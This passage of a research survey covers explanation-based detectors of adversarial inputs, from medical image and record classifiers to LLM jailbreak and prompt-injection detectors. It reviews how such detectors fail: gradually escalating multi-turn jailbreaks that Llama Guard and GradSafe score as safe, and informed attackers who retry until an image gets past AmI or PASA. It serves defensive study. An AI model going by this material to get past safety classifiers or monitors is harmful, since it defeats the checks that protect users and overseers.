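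*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) detects adversarial text by scoring each word by how the classifier's raw outputs react to it, sorting the scores by size and giving them to a second classifier. The few largest scores mattered most, probably because replacing two or three words is usually enough to fool the original classifier. *TextShield* (2023) trains a separate detector on each of several kinds of attribution, including plain and integrated gradients.

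*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee for classifiers that combine predictions from many copies of a text, each with most of its words removed. If an attacker can alter only a limited number of words, the method certifies a minimum rate at which the altered words will appear among those it reports as important. The main tests used 10,000 copies, each with 80% of the words removed, and a confidence level of 99%. The certified rate rises when the explanation reports more words and falls when the attacker can alter more of them. This kind of guarantee suits text better than photographs, because an attacker who wants a review to read naturally can't change every word.

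### Health records and chest X-rays

The reconstruction detectors described earlier learn what normal attribution maps look like and flag those they can't rebuild. Watson and Al Moubayed tested this approach on three medical classifiers in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. The first predicted patient deaths from the MIMIC-III hospital records, the second predicted hypertension from the Henan-Renmin records, and the third detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays.

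The LAVA attack on the records uses saliency scores to choose a small number of changes and avoids features that an expert would easily notice. It reduced accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin. Many altered records therefore still got the right prediction. The X-rays were attacked with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Two of the detectors are ordinary networks trained on SHAP values from both genuine and adversarial inputs. The anomaly detectors are autoencoders trained only on SHAP values from genuine inputs. One is a variational autoencoder, which learns a range of codes for each input instead of a single code. A small classifier then turns the reconstruction error into a decision. That classifier does learn from adversarial examples, so even the anomaly detectors have seen one attack. The figures are accuracies, and the last two columns show what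 happened when the attack in the test was new:

| Detector | MIMIC-III | Henan-Renmin | X-rays, Carlini–Wagner | X-rays, PGD | Trained on PGD, tested on Carlini–Wagner | Trained on Carlini–Wagner, tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, simple network | 77% | 81% | 100% | 99% | 58% | 46% |
| SHAP, convolutional network | – | – | 100% | 100% | 55% | 65% |
| SHAP, autoencoder | 65% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 79% |
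| SHAP, variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% | 85% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Kernel density | 67% | 67% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 66% |
| ML-LOO | – | – | 71% | 78% | 71% | 71% |

On X-rays, the detectors that were perfect against the attack they were trained on were nearly useless against a new one. ML-LOO had shown a similar weakness when it was trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on FGSM and PGD images. The variational autoencoder, which learned only normal attributions, did no worse on the new X-ray attack. This is better evidence than the ML-LOO result that such learning can help, though it covers just two attacks on one classifier.

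Kernel density, which uses no explanation, estimates how common an input's hidden-layer outputs are among normal inputs. It did about as well as the variational autoencoder on MIMIC-III and against the Carlini–Wagner attack on X-rays, and clearly better on Henan-Renmin. SHAP's advantage over it was largest when the attack was new. Watson and Al Moubayed say they improve on existing detectors by more than ten points in all settings, which is roughly true of the best SHAP detector in each column. But none of their detectors does this in every setting, and a hospital would have to choose one before knowing the attack.

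The kernel-density baseline may also have been weak. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, describe an earlier study of X-rays, skin images and eye scans. In that study, kernel density and three other detectors that use no attributions were very accurate against FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

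X-rays labelled with an enlarged heart made up 29% of the dataset but 40% of the images that the SHAP anomaly detectors misclassified. Watson and Al Moubayed found that the detectors wrongly flagged a higher share of these patients' images than of other images. A hospital that held back flagged images would therefore delay results more often for people with the condition.

### Attention and hostile prompts

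A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model do something its safety training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Neither has to resemble a harmless original, so a detector may be able to recognize it from the wording alone. A plain text classifier is therefore a stronger alternative to explanation-based detectors for these attacks than a plain image classifier is for faint changes to pixels.

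Explaining a model's output means identifying the parts of the prompt that produced it. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) proposes a useful test, which is that removing the text with the highest attributions should weaken the unsafe behaviour. Many detectors use signals from inside the model that haven't passed any such test.

Attention is one of these signals. When a language model produces a token (a word or part of one), each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights control how much information the head takes from each. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found that several kinds of jailbreak reduce models' attention to the harmful request itself.

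In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) measured how much attention Phi-2, a small language model, gives to the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's text. They ran each prompt through the model, generated one token and recorded the attention from each head in the last layer to each instruction token. With 20 instruction tokens and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers, which they fed to a random forest trained on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts.

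They compared the detector with classifiers trained on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and with GPT-4 asked to judge the prompt directly. The table gives F1 scores with thresholds that keep precision above 0.99. The new jailbreaks are variants that Siska and Sankaran generated with a team of language models:

| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
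|---|---|---|
| Attention, Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At that precision, an F1 of 0.86 means the detector caught about three quarters of the attacks and raised at most about four false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. The best embedding classifier did just as well on known jailbreaks but caught only about half of the new ones. However, the harmless prompts were ordinary factual questions, which look very different from most jailbreaks, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher with more varied users.

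Siska and Sankaran call their method explainable because they can draw the model's internal attention weights as a heat map. But the map covers the developer's instructions and doesn't identify the words in the user's prompt that caused the response.

Attention Tracker, another 2025 detector, looks for prompt injections. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested it on five models. If $A(I)$ is a head's total attention to the user's instruction and $A(D)$ its attention to the data the model is reading, the head's focus score is

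$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}.$$

The detector averages this score over heads that reliably shifted away from the instruction in training examples, and a low average suggests an injection. Its average AUC was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the model acts as an agent and the injections sit inside long outputs from software tools.

Reselecting the heads with AgentDojo examples raised the AUC only to 0.62. Kawasaki and Lee then gave every head its own weight and reached 0.94. In one model, attention to the user's instruction increased during an attack in 42% of heads, all of which the original method discards. AgentDojo supplied only 51 samples, so these figures are imprecise.

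A plain classifier on the last layer's activations reached 0.91 on AgentDojo, close to the weighted attention scores. When training and test data came from different benchmarks, however, its average AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the weighted scores. Attention seems to help mainly when the attacks are unfamiliar, much as SHAP did on X-rays. The focus score shows where attention shifted, but does not show that the shift changed the output.

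In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to recognise jailbreaks from each layer's outputs, then skipped the layers where the signal was strong. On a model whose safety training had been removed, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only attention components stopped 61 and disrupted 8. Jailbreaks that produced incoherent replies were counted as stopped. The intervention shows that the layers matter to the output, but it doesn't attribute the output to particular words in the prompt.

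*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) computes how much each token contributes to the score of an attention-based detector. The words of the harmful request contributed consistently in all three models shown. These attributions do not explain the response of the language model that the detector protects.

### Gradients and ordinary conversations

GradSafe adds a compliant reply, such as "Sure", to a prompt and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients. The detector therefore compares the new gradient with an average $g$ from known unsafe prompts:

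$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the error on the reply, $\theta$ is a selected group of the model's weights, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. This gradient has one number per weight instead of one per input feature, so GradSafe is an internal measurement and gives no information about which words mattered.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied it to 537 jailbreaks that people had spread over several turns. The AUC was 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by another language model, when they scored three turns at a time, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations. The threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not every alarm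 was false, but the detector would still have been unusable at that threshold. The image benchmarks may have a similar problem, since their normal test images came from the same collections as those used to build the detectors.

The results also depended on how much text Sheta and colleagues scored at once, on the attack and on the model. All the figures below use the real conversations:

| Text scored at once | Llama 3.1: AUC, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1: share caught at 10% false alarms | Llama 3.1: AUC, automated attacks | Qwen2.5: AUC, human-written attacks |
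|---|---|---|---|---|
| one user turn | 0.81 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| three user turns | 0.76 | 40% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| all user turns | 0.74 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The automated attacks start with innocuous questions and escalate gradually. When GradSafe scored three turns together, it usually gave these attacks safer scores than ordinary conversations, although nobody had designed them to fool it.

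The model's own confidence is a strong baseline, though most of the image studies leave it out. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured the probability of the most likely first token in the reply. This probability alone was an erratic detector, with AUCs from 0.05 to 0.92. They then put a short encouraging instruction before the prompt and rescaled the probabilities to make them less extreme. They tested this adjusted confidence on six models, using one automated attack and a set of hand-written ones. It beat GradSafe in all twelve comparisons, sometimes by very little, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.97, compared with 0.74 to 0.96 for GradSafe.

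Gradient Cuff, described in *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025), uses the size of a gradient instead of its direction. It flags a prompt if a slight change in the numbers representing it sharply changes the model's tendency to refuse. This is closer to a measure of prediction stability than to an explanation, since a large gradient suggests that a small change could flip the response from compliance to refusal.

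### Detectors that use no explanation

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a detector that combines incoming text with known harmful requests and checks whether the model produces harmful output, without using attention or gradients. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks and 81.5% of all attempts. Because it checks for the effect of an attack, it depends less on the wording, but it has to run the model again.

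*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of conversations between medical students and a simulated patient. The system rates each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethics and distraction, and a second classifier uses those four ratings to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. On 281 messages from 11 new conversations, it caught 82% of jailbreak attempts with a precision of 75%, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 8%. The attempts included rude or off-topic messages, which are probably easier to recognise than a carefully disguised request.

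Text classifiers can fail badly when the user's words look innocent. Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on the same conversations as GradSafe. Its AUC was 0.45 on the human-written attacks and at most 0.19 on the successful automated ones. Llama Guard can also classify a model's replies, where the harmful content of the automated attacks typically appears, but in this test it was given only the user's turns.

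## Security tests of the detectors against stronger attacks

A benchmark measures how often a detector catches attacks that researchers picked in advance, and nearly all the attacks described so far targeted only the model, not the detector. If a detector misses 1% of a benchmark's attacks, a real attacker who works out what the missed ones have in common can use that kind every time, and the 99% detection rate then gives no protection. Security depends on the worst input an attacker can produce, which an average over fixed attacks doesn't measure.

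Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a detector has a 94% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 12 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker:

- An unaware attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and tries to fool only the model.
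- An aware attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or its exact training data. This attacker can practise on a home-made copy and hope that the results carry over.
- An informed attacker has both the model and the detector, and plans for both.

The tests covered ten detectors from seven papers. None used explanations, but one was kernel density, the baseline in Watson and Al Moubayed's medical tests. Six did much worse than their developers had reported when an attacker who didn't know about the detector used a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, kernel density rated the adversarial photograph as more normal than the original 80% of the time. Attackers who knew about the detector got past all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two had a real effect only on simple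 images.

The detector that best resisted attack measures how much a prediction varies when random units of the network drop out. It caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images from an attacker who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack against it, it still caught 60% of the images, and would have seemed moderately secure if they had stopped there. But they traced their poor result to a flaw in the attack, and the corrected version succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as before, though still too small to see.

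### AmI and the 2019 re-test

The best-documented case for a detector built on explanations is AmI, which Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, designed for the face-recognition network VGG-Face. In one of their examples, VGG-Face took a slightly altered photograph of the actress Isla Fisher for the actor A. J. Buckley. The eyes, nose and mouth in the photograph were practically unchanged, so they reasoned that the network must have relied on something that people don't perceive. AmI looks for such cases as follows:

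1. Mark the eyes, nose and mouth in ten photographs, with a program to find the shapes and people to label them.
2. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and note which neurons change by more than the median for their layer.
3. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and note which neurons hardly change.
4. Keep the neurons that pass both tests, called witnesses, and repeat for the other facial features.
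5. Build a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons.
6. Run both versions on each new photograph and flag it if they name different people.

The third step removes neurons that respond to a new nose but also to many other changes. Tao and colleagues wanted neurons that change only if the nose changes, or equivalently, neurons that stay the same whenever the nose stays the same.

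In the paper's tests, AmI caught 94% of adversarial images from seven kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 9.91%. Feature squeezing caught 55%, with 23.3% false positives. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight, which it reserved for about the top 3% of submissions. In the three public reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), the reviewers asked about overlapping features such as beards and glasses, and about the manual work involved, but none asked for a test against an attacker who knows about the detector.

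Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, re-tested the AmI detector and found that it is not robust. AmI's true positive rate was 0%, below its false positive rate of 9.9%. The attack changed no pixel by more than 0.01, a limit about three times as strict as in most earlier work. Carlini got this limit privately from AmI's developers because their paper doesn't state how large a change the detector should withstand.

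Carlini's attacker made images that fooled the original network without taking AmI into account, then checked whether each image also got past AmI and started again if it didn't. The median number of attempts was 25. The attack is weak in that it ignores AmI when making the images, but it requires fairly strong access, either a copy of the detector or a login page that allows dozens of tries.

The 0% is therefore the share of persistent attackers that AmI stopped. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means that about 3% got through, and AmI may have stopped the other 97%, which is close to the published 94%. The two papers may disagree less about how AmI behaves than about what counts as a defence. Carlini's measure is the relevant one for security, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the failures in private and submit only the image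 that works.

The result also undermines the premise of AmI. A perturbation can act through the neurons that normally respond to noses, and in the images that evaded detection, strengthening those neurons did not change the wrong prediction.

### The reply about settings

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, had no part in the original work and re-ran both sides' experiments. They traced much of AmI's behaviour to a setting called β, which controls how sharply the second network strengthens its witness neurons. A witness with output $v$ becomes

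$$v' = \Bigl(2.15 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\Bigr)\,v,$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the minimum output and σ the standard deviation. With the default β of 60, a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum grows by a factor of 1.2. With β at 5, it grows by a factor of 1.6.

The original paper doesn't define β, and the default value didn't reproduce its results. Ma and colleagues could match the published detection rates only by choosing β separately for different attacks. The patch attack and the glasses attack, which adds a pair of printed spectacles, each came in two versions:

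| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, version 1 | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, version 2 | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, version 1 | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, version 2 | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't choose β to suit each attack, because that requires knowing which attack is coming. The table therefore counts against AmI, but it also supports the objection that Carlini's re-test used the default β of 60, while the published results seem to come from other values. Ma and colleagues set β to 5, tested AmI again on images made by Carlini's method, and report that it detected all of them.

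Ma and colleagues show output for only four images at the new setting. All four were detected, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. These images had got past AmI with β at 60, and an attacker facing the new setting would have selected different ones. They also give no false positive rate for the new setting.

They also object that Carlini counted only images on which both networks make the same mistake, which AmI misses by definition. That is true, but a security test checks whether an attacker can find such images when needed, and Carlini found one every time.

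Two of the three returned to the question with a larger experiment. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, used Carlini's published code to make 6,705 altered photographs. Many of these failed to fool even the original network, which makes it possible to see how often AmI raises an alarm when the prediction is still right:

| Outcome for the altered photograph | β = 60 | β = 5 |
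|---|---|---|
| Network still right, no alarm | 4,241 | 437 |
| Network still right, alarm | 10 | 4,948 |
| Network fooled, alarm | 10 | 1,320 |
| Network fooled, no alarm | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 photographs that fooled the network, but a detector that flagged every photograph would have done the same. AmI also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 photographs that the network still classified correctly, which are false positives under Ma and Ye's definitions. The second network disagreed with the original because it was almost always wrong. It identified the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 photographs.

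These photographs had small alterations, so the false positive rate on unaltered ones, which Ma and Ye don't report, could be lower than 92%. Their two columns also cover different images. β doesn't affect the original network, yet only 13 photographs fooled it in the first run and 1,320 in the second, so the first run must have left out about 1,300 of them. Ma and Ye mention that only 4,264 attacks ran successfully with β at 60, but don't explain why.

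The reply therefore shows that Carlini tested one setting of AmI and that another setting stops the same images. But that other setting flags almost everything, so the reply doesn't show that AmI is a useful detector. Ma and Ye themselves conclude that AmI depends too heavily on its settings to be practical. They also found that its results changed with the operating system and the software framework, though they show only three or four fooled images for each combination.

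### PASA against an informed attacker

Detectors that read saliency maps face a more direct threat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, found that an attacker with full access to a classifier and its explanation method can mislead both together, and Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, reports that such attacks remain possible. An ordinary-looking map therefore doesn't prove that an image is untouched. Images that fooled one kind of explanation method often failed to fool another. This supports using the ensemble detectors described earlier, but mainly against attackers who don't know which methods the ensemble contains.

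PASA, the detector that measures how an image's class scores and attributions react to noise, has faced an informed attacker. Bhusal and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the ResNet on which PASA had its best average. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about 26 of the 255 brightness steps:

| What the attacker planned for | Model fooled | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
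|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Model and attributions | 100% | 0.75 | 26 seconds |
| Model and class scores | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Model, attributions and class scores | 100% | 0.69 | 28 seconds |

The altered images were only slightly further from the originals than those from the ordinary attack, with an average L2 distance of 2.7 or 2.8 compared with 2.6.

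Bhusal and colleagues call PASA's performance competitive even under these attacks and point to the attacker's extra computation, but both claims are generous. An AUC of 0.69 means that PASA ranks a normal image as more suspicious than an adversarial one in 31% of pairs, up from 2%. The attack that accounted for the class scores but not the attributions caused most of that increase and took a third of a second. Even 28 seconds is no obstacle for an attacker who needs only one image. Bhusal and colleagues don't report what share of these attacks PASA catches at a false positive rate of 1%, which the operator of a website with a million images would need to know.

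A stronger attack might well push the AUC lower, because this one tried to make the attributions and scores resemble those of the original image, whereas PASA measures how they change under noise. The imitation was also poor, since the important regions of the two maps overlapped by only 43% on average. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that it's hard to keep a wrong label while faking the original image's integrated-gradients map. They may be right, but a badly designed attack would give the same result, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector did.

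The same images also lowered MagNet's AUC from 0.91 to 0.51, although nobody designed them to fool MagNet. Feature squeezing's AUC rose from 0.13 to 0.54 and TWS's from 0.14 to 0.35, which contradicts Bhusal and colleagues' statement that all the detectors did considerably worse. PASA still had the highest AUC of the five detectors.

### Why a secure detector would imply a secure classifier

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the gap in difficulty between rejecting a suspicious image and classifying it correctly is smaller than it seems. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the original, the model labels the original correctly, and every altered version within ε either gets the correct label or is rejected. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at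 distance ε/2.

The classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$, which lies within ε/2 of some original $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier returns its label for $\hat x$. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always finds something, because the original $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$ first, but that does no harm. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ can't exceed the distance from $x$ to $\hat x$ plus the distance from $\hat x$ to $x'$:

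$$d(x, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust out to ε, so any image that it accepts within that distance of $x$ has the correct label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

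Tramèr's classifier can't be run in practice, because searching all the images within ε/2 is intractable for a deep network, but it can be used to check published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any that exists, then either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the results don't hold against all attacks.

Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easy. If it did, an impractical classifier would be no surprise. But Tramèr points to evidence that robust classification is limited by data instead. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so it doesn't obviously need more computation, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used.

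To turn a paper's figures into a claim about robustness, Tramèr uses the bound

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR} - \text{error},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses, and the last term is the model's ordinary error rate. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known. Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector for CIFAR-10, for example, implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, where the best classifier managed 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, which is probably the main reason for the gap. Later attacks broke several of the detectors completely.

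One of the two exceptions was Jha and colleagues' masking test, the only one of the 14 detectors that this account has described as built on attributions. Its figures imply at least 30% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 1/255, compared with 55% for the best classifier. But it passes the check only because its claimed performance is modest: it wrongly flags a third of normal photographs. The other exception was a noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, but Bhusal and colleagues note that another group has since found a way to evade it.

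Tramèr didn't examine PASA, which came later, but the same arithmetic applies. At ε = 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with thresholds set for 5% false positives, PASA missed at most 5.6% of the images from FGSM, PGD or BIM. If that held for every attack of this size, robust accuracy would be at least 89% on images that the model normally gets right. The implied classifier would then reach that accuracy against changes of 32/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% robust accuracy at 13/255. So PASA's low miss rate almost certainly doesn't hold against all attacks, and the informed-attacker test, at a smaller distance, also suggests that it doesn't.

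Where developers have proved their results, classifiers and detectors have about the same robust accuracy when the detector's distance is twice the classifier's, as the theorem predicts. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

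The theorem applies only to distance measures that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy it, so the theorem does not apply to Jha and colleagues' good results against patches. However, those results also came from tests against attackers who ignored the detector.

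### What a convincing test would contain

A detector's developers should state in advance which changes it is meant to withstand and what the attacker knows. Otherwise nobody can say whether an attack counts, as Carlini found with AmI. They should also fix every setting before testing and keep it the same for every attack.

The test should include both a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector and a serious attempt by an attacker who knows about it. For the second attack, Carlini and Wagner recommend a single objective that is lowest when the model is wrong and the detector does not flag the input. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, follows this practice in its final evaluation, which uses attacks on both the classifier and the detector.

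When an informed attack fails, the developers have to find out why. They can test the attack by allowing very large changes, because it should succeed every time once the changes are large enough. Tramèr describes a detector for MNIST digits that supposedly caught most attacks up to an L2 size of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore have substituted a genuine digit, which a detector should not flag, so the failure showed that the attack was weak.

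Carlini and Wagner ask for both error rates, including the true positive rate at 1% false positives, and for results on more datasets than MNIST. The false positive rate should be measured on unmodified inputs, with the same settings as the detection rate. Tramèr would also report the robust accuracy of the model and detector together, to compare it with that of the best classifier at half the perturbation distance. Published code also matters because without it others have to rebuild the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did for seven of the ten they tested. Both sides in the dispute over AmI released their code, which allowed the dispute to go as far as it did.

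A proof can sometimes replace the search for attacks, as with *EnsembleSHAP*, the method for classifiers that vote over many shortened copies of a text. An attacker who alters a few words can change the votes only of copies that contain at least one of them. The attacker can therefore flip the overall result only if the altered words appear in many of the copies that vote for the new class, which raises those words' importance scores. The certified rate described earlier follows from this and holds for every attack within the word limit, including unknown ones. Someone still has to recognise the reported words as altered.

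## Experiments in which people look for altered images

The detectors described so far work automatically, but researchers designed saliency maps for people to read. Someone looking at a map might notice an attack that a detector misses, or at least reject the wrong prediction. Few experiments test this by asking participants to find altered images. More often, participants judge whether a label fits a picture or guess what a model predicted.

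### Accepting or rejecting a wrong label

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They altered ImageNet photographs from 20 classes with a repeated version of FGSM, which cut the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 77% to 8%. Five workers looked at each image with the network's label and answered yes or no to whether the label was relevant to the image.

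In the first version, the workers saw the whole altered photograph without an explanation. In the second, they saw only the explanation, which showed the eight regions that LIME rated as most important for the wrong label and hid the rest of the photograph.

The workers accepted 22.01% of the wrong labels when they saw the whole image and 30.80% when they saw the explanation. These figures match the paper's error rates if a label counts as accepted when at least four of the five workers said yes. The attack flipped the prediction for 69.35% of the photographs, so the whole-image figure amounts to 15.26% of all photographs.

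Stock and Cisse treat the increase as a benefit, because the explanation lets a user see why the network's label is plausible. In one example, the network labelled an altered picture of a jeep as an ambulance, and the explanation picked out a red cross. For catching attacks, however, the increase is a drawback, since the workers let through 31% of the wrong labels instead of 22%. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, cites the experiment as an example of people uncritically agreeing with incorrect predictions.

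I'm not sure the experiment supports either reading.

The second version hid most of the picture, which left workers with less evidence against a label. Stock and Cisse found that some explanations drew attention to a small object that was in the image, such as a tripod, while others created an ambiguous scene in which "torch" or "honeycomb" looked plausible. They didn't test showing the whole image with a map beside it, or showing the same number of random regions, so we can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of hiding everything else.

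Even without an explanation, the workers rejected the attack's labels more readily than the network's ordinary mistakes. When the same network misclassified unaltered photographs, at least four of five workers accepted its label in 58% of cases, often because the labelled object was also in the picture. But the workers never had to say whether someone had altered an image.

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found a similar drawback in an experiment with no adversarial attack. Their 1,200 participants identified biological species with a model's help, and those who saw explanations repeated its predictions more often, including the wrong ones.

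### Guessing what the model predicted

A map might still warn people that a model is relying on something they would ignore. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested this with 160 people. Each participant saw a series of photographs with two possible labels and guessed which label a ResNet-50 had chosen. One group of 40 saw only the photographs, and a second also saw saliency maps. A third saw each photograph with four example images from the two categories, and the last saw both maps and examples.

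The 89 photographs included about equal numbers of correct predictions, ordinary mistakes and "natural adversarial images". Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people find easy to recognise but classifiers confidently get wrong. For example, the network labelled one accordion a breastplate.

Folke and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the guesses, in which each condition adds a number to the log-odds of being right. For natural adversarial images without explanations, the log-odds are −1.06, which corresponds to a probability of

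$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.06}} \approx 0.26.$$

The map adds 1.01, which raises the probability to 0.49. The same calculation gives the share of correct guesses in every condition, for a typical participant and category:

| What participants saw | Natural adversarial images | Ordinary mistakes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Photograph and map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
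| Photograph and examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Photograph, map and examples | 47% | 39% | 88% |

With two labels to choose from, 26% is much worse than chance (50%). Folke and colleagues think participants assumed the network would choose the same label they would. The map weakened that assumption but only raised their accuracy to about chance.

The map also did little harm on correct predictions, where wrong guesses rose from 3% to 5%. The examples were less useful overall, because participants gained about 10 points on natural adversarial images but lost 9 on correct predictions. Folke and colleagues describe the benefit of maps on natural adversarial images as about four times that of examples, though their coefficients imply a little more than twice.

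Nobody had altered these photographs, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about perturbations. Whatever misled the network was part of the visible scene, so a map could highlight it. An adversarial perturbation can be spread faintly over every pixel, and an attacker can choose one that keeps the map looking normal. Folke and colleagues preferred natural images partly because they expected people to notice the distortion in many artificial ones. People may notice large perturbations, but probably not changes of a few brightness steps.

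The task also differs from checking a model's output, where people can read the predicted label and don't need to guess it. Anyone who sees the word "breastplate" next to a picture of an accordion will know, even without a map, that something is wrong.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which maps helped much less. The 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, looked at 14 unaltered photographs and predicted whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each. For every photograph, they could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

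Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14. The maps didn't make participants more confident. Across all groups, participants were right 79.4% of the time when the network was right, but did worse than chance when it detected an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

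The two experiments' results probably differ partly because only one showed participants a map for the image they were judging. Folke and colleagues' participants saw that map, while Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants had to use maps for other images to predict what the network would do with a new one. The second task is harder, and a person checking a suspicious image would normally have that image's map. Alqaraawi and colleagues also chose photographs with middling scores, because high-scoring ones had been too easy to predict in pilot studies.

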